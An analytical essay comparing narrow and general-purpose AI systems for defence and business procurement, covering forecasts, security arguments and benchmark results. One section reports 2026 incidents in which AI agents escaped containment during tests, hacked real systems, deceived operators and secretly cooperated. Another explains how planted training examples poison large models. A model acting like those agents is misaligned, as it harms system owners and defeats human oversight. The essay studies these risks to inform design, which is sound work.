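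The case for using general-purpose models now is strong for work that is varied, infrequent and easy to check. It is weaker for a permanent task with plenty of good data, where the buyer can pay to develop a narrow system once and use it for years.

### How long a purchase has to pay off

How long a system stays in use depends partly on how fast AI improves. Stanley said the Pentagon's older programmes too often delivered technology that was "obsolete upon arrival". If a narrow system takes five years to buy, general-purpose models may be able to do its task before the first military unit receives it.

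AI has mostly progressed faster than recent forecasts predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

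Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached 100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and Todd says it did so in April. That date is less certain than the revenue figure, because it is hard to reconcile with Huxiu's figure of 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra at the same reliability. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow, particularly for mathematics.

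The scoring is informative, but it covers a short period, and Todd chose the predictions. Past forecasts that were too slow don't prove that today's are too slow. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Although the models improved faster than expected, most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

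Informed people still disagree widely about what comes next in AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. One reason for the change is that AI research, like the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced so quickly, contains many well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. Another is evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

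Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this feedback will go that far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI will produce something like a decade of progress in six months using a fixed stock of computers. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the same conversation, puts the chance of such an acceleration above 50%.

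An invented example shows what this disagreement means for a buyer. A company orders a narrow system on 1 January 2027. It costs $10 million and saves $4 million a year from delivery until something better replaces it. The total gain is:

gain = annual saving × years in use − purchase cost

| Something better replaces the system at the start of | Gain if delivery takes six months | Gain if delivery takes five years |
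|---|---|---|
| 2030, as Patel's forecast might suggest | $0 | −$10 million |
| 2032, the median guess of US national security practitioners for AGI | $8 million | −$10 million |
| 2040, Erdil's median for full automation | $40 million | $22 million |

The company at least breaks even on all three dates if delivery is quick, but loses everything on two of them if delivery is slow. The buyer often can't influence the date of AGI, but can influence the delivery time. Stanley says the Pentagon has cut the time to award certain flexible contracts from years to as little as 45 days, although that doesn't include the time to deliver a working system.

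The table also understates the value of narrow systems, because a system keeps working after a better one appears. Once the company has paid the $10 million, it should replace the system only if the gain from switching exceeds the cost. If the old system costs $500,000 a year to run and a general-purpose model would do the same work for $2 million, the company should keep the old one, even if AGI exists.

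A five-year purchasing process would be even worse for a general-purpose model than for a narrow one, because the model would be several generations old on delivery. Obsolescence is a good reason to buy quickly and sign contracts that allow upgrades, but it does not by itself favour general-purpose models.

### When a rival sets the standard

The main military argument for general-purpose models is that an army's system is adequate only if it holds up against the enemy's. A company that competes only on cost can keep its old system as long as it still saves money, but an army may not have that choice. The argument has an ordinary form and an extreme one.

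An opponent could use a general-purpose model to combine reports, plan supplies and adapt its tactics, and so make decisions faster. Stanley claims that AI systems reduced the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. If that is even roughly right, a force with good vehicle detectors but a slow headquarters would be at a serious disadvantage against such an opponent.

In the extreme version of this argument, AGI gives one country a sudden and decisive lead. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, lists "wonder weapons" first, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate. The other four problems are wider shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who can develop weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between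 competing states.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), also take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously. They expect that if one country tried to dominate AI, other states would see this as a threat to their survival and sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking that country's data centres. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

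The danger both works describe comes from future systems far more capable than today's general-purpose models, so neither work shows that an army should give today's models to its logistics offices. A state that takes the danger seriously needs good intelligence about its rivals' AI projects, strong cyber defences and a plan for its own research. It could do all this and still use narrow systems for most of its routine work.

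A common reply to the rival argument is that broad adoption matters more than having the most advanced system first. Grossman and Goldman think armed forces are running "the wrong race" when they hurry to deploy ever more powerful models. They argue that a good enough model, built by people who understand the data and connected to a working military system, is worth more than the latest one. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule, the Tizzy angle, to plot courses towards German bombers. The rule raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude.

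The argument's modern example is a narrow system. After Russian jamming cut the radio link between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, Ukraine reportedly responded with image models that lock onto the target's pixels before the drone enters the jammed area and then steer it without the pilot. More expensive weapons had used similar technology since the 1970s. Ukraine gained from putting it on cheap, mass-produced drones, and did not need anything close to general intelligence.

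Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects AI's effect on military power to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as the technology. Mitre and Predd accept much of this. They regard nuclear weapons as a rare invention that changed the military balance almost at once, and think that how well institutions adopt a technology usually matters more.

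However, the argument about adoption concerns how to use AI, and it can favour general-purpose models too. A single model that a million people can use for their own tasks may spread through an organisation faster than hundreds of specialised systems.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle gives a different reason to doubt a sudden lead. Even an AGI could not assemble parts or measure the real world by itself. It might design a new missile quickly, but a laboratory would still have to make and test the materials, a test range would have to confirm that the prototype works, and a factory would have to change its production lines. If intelligence becomes abundant, these physical stages will limit the speed of progress. Lavelle therefore wants the US to invest in flexible factories, test ranges and satellite links, and warns against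 relying on always having the best AI.

Lavelle's argument is convincing for missiles and aircraft but much less so for cyberattacks, which need no factory and which an attacker can rehearse on copies of the victim's software. Mitre and Predd's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to the most worrying case.

### Buying narrow systems while preparing for general ones

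A buyer who can't tell whether Patel or Erdil is right can hedge by buying narrow systems that pay off quickly while preparing to replace them. In the invented example, the purchase with six-month delivery at least breaks even on all three dates, so the company can go ahead with it without settling the argument about AGI.

The preparation needn't cost much. The buyer can insist on owning the labelled data and test cases, which will be just as useful for testing a general-purpose model later. It can sign short contracts and require interfaces that let it replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the system. Once or twice a year, it can run the current general-purpose models on the same test cases to check whether the narrow system is still worth using. Some of Lavelle's investments are hedges too, since flexible factories and better test ranges are useful to an army whether or not AGI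 arrives.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 takes a similar approach. Lawfare notes that many of its provisions concern current AI, but it also addresses future capabilities. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries responsible for purchasing, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the AI office.

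The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must analyse which technologies could lead to AGI over different periods, from today's leading models to computer chips that imitate the brain. It must also assess how adversaries might develop and use AGI, and prepare defences.

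The act also requires the committee to look at the nearer term by studying how integrating "advanced or general purpose" AI into the Pentagon's networks would affect commanders. The resulting strategy must cover people's ability to override the AI, the necessary money, staff and infrastructure, and measurable goals for budget decisions. The committee must meet at least every three months. By 31 January 2027, the Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress and publish the unclassified part.

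No record of the committee's meetings or findings appears to be public, though it should have met at least twice by December 2026 if the Pentagon set it up on time. Stanley, a member by law, did not mention the committee in his statement to Congress six weeks after the deadline. The January report should give the first real indication of whether anyone has done the work.

Other parts of the government have adopted more ambitious names. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, but its mission and existing programmes stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The White House's separate Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

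The committee's legal basis, section 1535, expires on 31 December 2027, more than four years before the practitioners' median date for AGI and about twelve years before Erdil's date for full automation. The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would make preparing for AGI a continuing duty of the Pentagon's AI office. Without this or a similar measure, the official mandate to prepare will end before most forecasters expect AGI to arrive.

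## The case for choosing narrow systems because they are safer

Some researchers would choose narrow systems even where general-purpose models do the work better. They expect a system with fewer abilities to have fewer ways to cause harm and to be easier to test and control. The idea is older than today's general-purpose models. Its supporters disagree about whether to limit how many tasks a system can do or how freely it can act.

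### Tools, services and a limit on AGI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea of "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents* reproduces his definitions of a tool and an agent. Both use the available data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then shows the user a summary of the calculation, whereas the agent carries out the action.

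Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and nothing in the software's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking it. He thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, and that future AI would probably work the same way. He recommended this design but did not ask for a ban on agents or require the tool to be narrow. It could be an AGI that answers questions on any subject, as long as people decide what to do with the answers.

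In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a large collection of AI services instead of a single general agent. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones on request, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. A translation service, for example, would not keep changing itself while in use. Developers would improve it centrally and test each new version before release.

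Researchers worry that an agent with an open-ended goal would try to get money, computing power and protection against being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. A translation service has no use for them, since its task ends once it has translated the text. Drexler argues that this is true however intelligent the service is.

Drexler argues that a highly rational system need not be a maximiser with far-reaching aims. Some people concluded that it must be, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single quantity, called utility. But a program that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices, so it satisfies the theorem without having any long-term aim. Several rational systems together also need not maximise anything, because they can compete. For example, a client could have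 one service propose a plan and another look for mistakes in it.

Drexler thought general agents would offer little that AI services could not. He suggested guidelines to keep developers on the safer path, but did not want to outlaw general agents. The services could have broad knowledge, since a translator, for example, does better if it knows a lot about the world. Many of them could be general-purpose models confined to one task.

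*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further and would forbid some systems. Aguirre wants to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to AGI, which he defines as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Several large companies were by then openly trying to build AGI. He would still build many other kinds of AI as tools for people to use in medicine, research and consumer products. The closing chapter proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level. Humanity could later decide to go further, after a worldwide discussion and with strong safety guarantees.

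Such a limit is harder to define now than in early 2025. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, as VentureBeat reported, but an AI could not keep a small shop out of debt. A regulator would have to decide whether systems like these are above or below human level.

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that debates about dangerous AI focus on whether it could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and neglect how militaries already use it for surveillance and choosing targets. They oppose using commercial general-purpose models for this work. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public text containing personal information, and cannot reliably prevent that information from helping someone find and target people. The models also give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems they are connected to. The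 three conclude that militaries may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models.

This is a strong argument about where a military model comes from, but a weaker one for making it narrow. An army could train its own general-purpose model on data it has checked. It could also train a narrow targeting system on stolen phone records, which would be just as bad for the people whose records were stolen.

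### Parameters, mixed data and permissions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the most detailed technical case that specialised systems are more secure. They argue first that the more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) a model has, the harder it is to protect from an attacker who plants false examples in the training data.

The usual defence is to remove outliers, meaning examples that look very different from the rest. A simplified calculation shows why this gets harder. Suppose each example affects d parameters, and honest examples differ from the average by about 1 on each. By Pythagoras' theorem, a typical honest example is about √d away from the average. A filter cannot remove everything at that distance without throwing out the honest data, so the attacker places false examples just as far away, all in the same direction. The honest differences mostly cancel out, while the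 false ones add up. If the attacker controls a share ε of the data, the result is:

shift in the average = ε × √d

With 1% of the data, the attacker shifts the average by 0.1 if d is 100, and by 10 if d is a million. (Better filters look for suspicious directions as well as distances, and can prevent much of this damage, but they need more computation.)

Privacy can also be harder to protect in a large model. The leading method, differential privacy, hides each person's contribution by adding a little random noise to every parameter at each training step. More parameters mean more noise in total, so the developer of a large model may have to accept less privacy or less accuracy.

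If a company trains a model only on invoices, a planted example has to look like an invoice, and an accountant can check it. A general-purpose model learns from a large part of the web, where the data is so mixed that almost nothing looks out of place.

There is some evidence that propaganda gets into such data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Digital Forensic Research Lab's investigation of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the archive's English-language material from a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda grew from 37 items to about 40,000. The investigators also got Meta's Llama 3.1 model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. But Meta released that model in July 2024, so the later growth in Pravda material cannot be the cause. Reproducing an article on request also doesn't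 show that the model would give false answers to ordinary questions.

Narrow systems can also be safer because they limit what users can enter. A fraud filter might accept thirty numbers about a payment, while a chatbot may accept a whole book. A longer input gives an attacker more room for a "jailbreak", a text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

These arguments fit small models better than specialised ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count even a video recommender with trillions of parameters as specialised, but it has all the weaknesses that come with size. It also learns from the behaviour of millions of unknown accounts, some of them fake. A buyer who wants the security benefits must therefore ask how large the model is and where its data comes from, as well as how many tasks it performs.

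Their other arguments come from software engineering and apply to specialised systems of any size. Engineers divide a large program into modules with one job each so they can test each one separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for many years, and nearly all modern software relies on it.

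A module with one job also needs few permissions. The invoice model reads a scanned page and returns three fields. It does not need the internet, the company's files or a camera, so its owner can block its access to all of them. If someone hacks the model or it goes wrong, the worst it can do is return three wrong fields.

A wrong amount can still be a serious error if another program pays it without checking, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede. They cite research in which a language model that only wrote replies to emails could spread a malicious message from one mailbox to the next, because the email program sent whatever the model produced.

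The company could also use permissions to confine a general-purpose model to the same three fields and block its access to everything else. Much of the engineering argument is therefore a reason to confine any AI system, whether narrow or general. The narrow model still has an advantage in testing. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) observe in *Just aware enough* that systems for a specific domain are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because their scope and success criteria are limited.

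Using one system for everything also means that one failure can affect everyone. The foreign intruders who broke into Microsoft's cloud email in 2023 were targeting US institutions, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the breach may have put all of Microsoft's customers at risk. They want organisations to use interchangeable modules from different suppliers, so that a fault in one product does not stop everything. They also object that the EU's AI Act regulates some specialised systems more strictly than general-purpose ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on eyes.

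### When general-purpose agents left their limits

In July and August 2026, general-purpose agents broke out of their permitted limits in several incidents and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the main disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI reported that a model it was evaluating had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic reported three real-world incidents during its own cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute published an incident report on 4 August, and soon afterwards *Wired* reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment.

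According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the incidents showed that agents could carry out a hack from start to finish without help, deceive human operators and secretly work together. The harm they describe is the intrusions themselves, and they give no figure for losses. Shortly afterwards, campaign groups asked for a federal investigation, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and members of a House subcommittee requested a briefing. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI's abilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

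Several of these incidents happened during tests, some of them of hacking ability, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in an ordinary office. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also ask what instructions the testers had given, because a badly worded instruction can make a model look disobedient.

Even so, the incidents are good evidence for one advantage of narrow systems, which is that their limited abilities provide a second protection if confinement fails. The safety of a capable general-purpose agent depends on its confinement, which failed here even though AI specialists were in charge. A vehicle detector can't break into another company, even if someone forgets to block its internet access, because it can only mark vehicles.

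The case against general-purpose models is weaker when they have little autonomy. A model that translates a document and then stops has the same broad knowledge as the agents in these incidents, but no tools to act with.

### A survey of national security practitioners

Few people have asked the likely users of such systems which kind they would prefer. The Institute for Security and Technology did so in the survey that also produced the median date of 2032 for AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which combination of purpose and autonomy developers should prioritise:

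| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | 22% | 28% |
| General purpose | 28% | 10% |

Half of those who answered chose a narrow purpose and 38% a general one. Half also chose low autonomy and 38% high autonomy, so the respondents were no keener on narrowness than on human control. The survey report does not explain the remaining 12% in either case. The clearest result is that few respondents wanted a system that is both general and highly autonomous, which is roughly what Aguirre would forbid.

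The survey had 111 respondents, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. It ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, ending six days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the answers were not a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

The percentages may not reflect the opinion of the whole profession. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, all the respondents were based in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people with a special interest in AI's risks may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Its executive director, Aguirre, presented *Keep the Future Human* on its podcast. The survey's researchers say they alone are responsible for the analysis.

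Other answers suggest that respondents thought narrow autonomous systems could be harmful. A majority (56%) wanted a firm rule against AI that kills without human authorisation, and many such weapons would be narrow. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its task. Nearly half said this would depend entirely on how the system was built.

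### Will users turn tools into agents?

The best-known reply to Karnofsky comes from the writer Gwern, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not be content with tools for long. Part of the argument is economic. By Amdahl's law, if a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade, a trading firm that keeps the person can at most double its speed, and a competitor that removes the person will get the trades first.

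The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people and chess programs play as teams. At first, the people chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Today the people mostly help to prepare openings. Similarly, an officer who approves hundreds of an AI system's recommendations a day can gradually lose the ability to spot a bad one.

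Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent may learn faster because it can choose which data to collect and which parts of a problem deserve more computation. A short proof shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but the agents that broke into other people's systems in the summer of 2026 evidently had not learned this.

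Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. The Pentagon could have limited its staff to chatbots, but it has deployed more than 60,000 agents. Yet Gwern's argument counts much more against tools than against narrow systems, because a narrow system can also be autonomous. The image software on Ukrainian drones steers them to a target without a pilot, and it can't do anything else. A buyer who needs speed can therefore remove the human operator without buying a more general system. Drexler also expects the need for fast reactions to tempt people to hand over tactical control on battlefields and in markets. He sees less to gain from handing over strategic decisions, because they are less urgent and people have time to judge the advice.

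The argument is a bigger problem for organisations that rely on restricting what a general-purpose model can do. If the invoice system contains one, an engineer can let it read the contracts too, then write to suppliers, then make small payments. Each change saves time and takes little work. With a model trained only on invoices, the company would have to buy or build something new at every step, and someone would probably ask whether it was safe.

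### Joined systems and misuse

Several narrow systems together can do what none of them could do alone. Suppose one system predicts which spare parts an army will need, another orders them, and a third moves money between budgets to pay for them. If the first makes a bad prediction, the second buys the parts and the third takes the money from fuel, so together they shift the army's budget from fuel to spare parts, although nobody designed them to do that. If the first system then learns from the new orders, it may treat them as evidence that its prediction was right.

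Testing each system separately doesn't rule out harmful combinations. Ten systems can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and any of these could be harmful. Meertens and colleagues argue that testing individual drones reveals little about what a whole swarm can do. Drexler accepts that combined services could behave like a general agent, perhaps without anyone intending it, and calls for more research on how to prevent this.

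Drexler thinks designers can easily prevent AI systems from colluding, partly because a fixed program cannot negotiate or adapt to another's plans. The agents that secretly cooperated in 2026 were adaptable general-purpose models, so those incidents do not refute him. They do suggest that an organisation loses much of the safety of a modular design if it puts a general-purpose agent in charge of connecting the modules. It can keep more of that safety by using fixed connections, limiting how much money or material one system can move, and testing the whole chain.

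Besides causing accidents, narrow systems can do great harm while working exactly as their owners want. Recommendation systems do only one job, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider them a possible threat to democracy when they amplify hate speech and people act on it. Drexler admits that the AI services he describes could help criminals and hostile states, and that some would please users while harming them. The survey's respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat from AI, with 72% placing it in their top three.

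Weapons are the clearest case. A small drone that finds and kills people needs no general intelligence, and it could be cheap enough to produce in very large numbers. One respondent compared such drones to weapons of mass destruction, and noted that those are not generally sold in shops. Aguirre's limit on general capability would not cover such a drone. To stop it, governments would need rules on the weapon itself, such as the ban on killing without human authorisation that 56% of the respondents supported.

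## Whether specialised or general systems do the same task better

According to the safety argument, buyers should accept narrow systems even where these do less, so the size of the shortfall matters. It has to be measured, because no theorem can settle it in advance. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same cases, similar training data and similar computing power, but few published comparisons do all three. The winner is often also the newer or larger system, which makes it hard to tell whether specialisation made the difference.

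### Weather, proteins, chess and tables

Traditional weather forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to calculate, from the laws of physics, how conditions in each cell will change. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records instead. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, then uses each prediction to make the next. It beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the centre began running its own AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics model, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

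Both methods start from much the same observations, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it shows only that specialised AI can beat a physics simulation, and doesn't test it against general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. GraphCast describes the atmosphere at one moment with about 235 million numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent general-purpose model, can take in about one million tokens (word fragments) at a time (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so a model like it could not read that input.

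In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and its median score was about 92 out of 100. The test was unusually clean because no entrant could have seen the answers. However, AlphaFold 2 beat other specialised methods, so the contest did not compare it with a general-purpose model.

Chess allows a direct comparison because people can write positions and moves as text. In August 2025 the data-science site Kaggle held a tournament for general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen estimated its strength at about 1,200 rating points, the level of a casual player. The specialised program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,600. If D is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

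expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a rating gap of 2,400 points, o3 would be expected to score about one point in a million games against Stockfish. This estimate is rough because people and chess programs have separate rating lists, and o3 is now an old model. Stockfish's advantage comes from examining millions of positions a second, far more than a language model can examine by writing out its reasoning in words.

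In predicting from tables, a broader specialist system has beaten narrower ones. A bank, for example, might have one row per customer and want to predict who will repay a loan. For years the best method was to build a new set of decision trees for each table. TabPFN, published in January 2025, did better on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and took 2.8 seconds, compared with four hours of tuning for the older methods. The 2.8 seconds exclude TabPFN's original training on about 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN is still a specialist because it does only one kind of task, but it works on tables about any subject, while each of the older systems was built for one table.

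### From AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, general-purpose models overtook specialists in about a year. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

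AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its developers first had a version of Gemini translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and learned from each one that passed the check. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how it also generated and practised on millions of variations of the hardest contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2, which handled only geometry, solved its problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

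| Year | Systems | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (specialised) | 4 of 6 problems | People translated the problems into Lean; up to three days for a problem |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model (general-purpose) | 5 of 6 problems each | Ordinary language; two sessions of 4.5 hours, as for students |
| 2025 | General-purpose models then available to the public | At most 13 of 42 points | Same problems as the other 2025 models |
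| 2026 | Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | Full marks | That year's contest problems |

South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reported the 2025 gold medals, which came from models that the public could not use. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Willison, credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per question, and denied using a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google's entry was less purely general. Its developers had trained it on solutions to mathematical problems and given it hints for the Olympiad, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

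Gizmodo reported that the public models scored below the 19 points needed for even a bronze medal. So a broad model was not enough by itself in 2025, and the companies' added training and computation made a large difference. Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores a year later, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The problems change every year, so the scores in the table are not strictly comparable.

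Specialised provers kept improving too. The Lean project's milestones for January 2026 include AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for university students. But by then general-purpose models had begun to move from competition problems to research.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows at most like n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n increases. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

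OpenAI had not trained this model specifically for mathematics, given it software for searching proofs, or aimed it at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. The proof solves a geometric problem with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field of mathematics. A system trained only on geometry would probably have missed that connection. One trained on all of mathematics might have found it, so the proof is better evidence for the value of broad mathematical training than of general training.

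The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for s greater than 1 and can be extended to every complex number except 1. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

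Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematical work of the highest difficulty no longer needs an AI system built only for mathematics, which a buyer could reasonably have thought necessary in 2024. It doesn't show that a specialised prover would have failed, because nobody ran one on the problem with the same computing power and the same mathematician to guide it.

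### Finance and medicine

In finance, whether a general or specialised system does better has depended on the task. Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on about half financial documents and half general text. Later that year, researchers tried GPT-4 on some of the same tests. On questions that required a series of calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. But a far smaller model trained on labelled examples easily beat GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and companies in financial agreements.

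In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM scored about 67% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in December 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% the following May. By November 2023, Microsoft researchers had got GPT-4 to about 90% without additional medical training. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and took the most common answer from several attempts.

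The models in these comparisons were not evenly matched, although the results are often cited as defeats for specialisation. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training data, and Microsoft's method used several times more computation per question than a single answer does. BloombergGPT and the Med-PaLM models were also large language models with broad training. The results show that a strong new general-purpose model can beat an older one adapted to a profession, but not what would happen if the new model were adapted as well.

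A comparison from July 2025 is more favourable to specialised models. Google's MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on the same kind of exam questions. That was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model about 25 times as large. Exam questions are a poor test of how well a model would work with real patients, but a hospital that must run its AI on its own computers might accept the slightly lower score in exchange for a much smaller model.

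### Finding flaws in software

Cybersecurity has the most useful recent evidence, because two companies compared versions of the same model.

In April 2026 Francis DeSouza, Google Cloud's operations chief, said Google did not plan a separate security version of Gemini. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, Google had once expected to need many specialised models, but the core model kept improving in every domain, including programming. DeSouza recommended giving a strong general-purpose model good tools, access controls and information about the customer's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile offering security-focused models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber, to selected organisations.

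DeSouza gave no scores, and Google had taken the opposite view a year earlier. Google said then that its security model Sec-Gemini v1 beat other models by over 10% on two security tests, Cyber Daily reported. Google also said the model could consult its databases of known flaws and attackers, so some of the lead may have come from better information rather than specialised training.

Google changed course again in July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its small Gemini 3.5 Flash model trained further to find, confirm and repair software flaws (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). The developers ran it a fixed number of times on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It found 55 different confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

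The most useful comparison is between the security model's 55 and the general-purpose model's 47. Both have the same base and had the same number of attempts, so the 17% improvement is probably due to the security training. The result for Opus 4.6 is less informative because newer Claude models refused the task and Google could not include them. Most of the ability was already in the general-purpose model, but specialising it still helped. In another test, on especially difficult flaws, the security model also clearly beat 3.6 Flash, a newer general-purpose model, so a company that had waited for the next general model would have been worse off.

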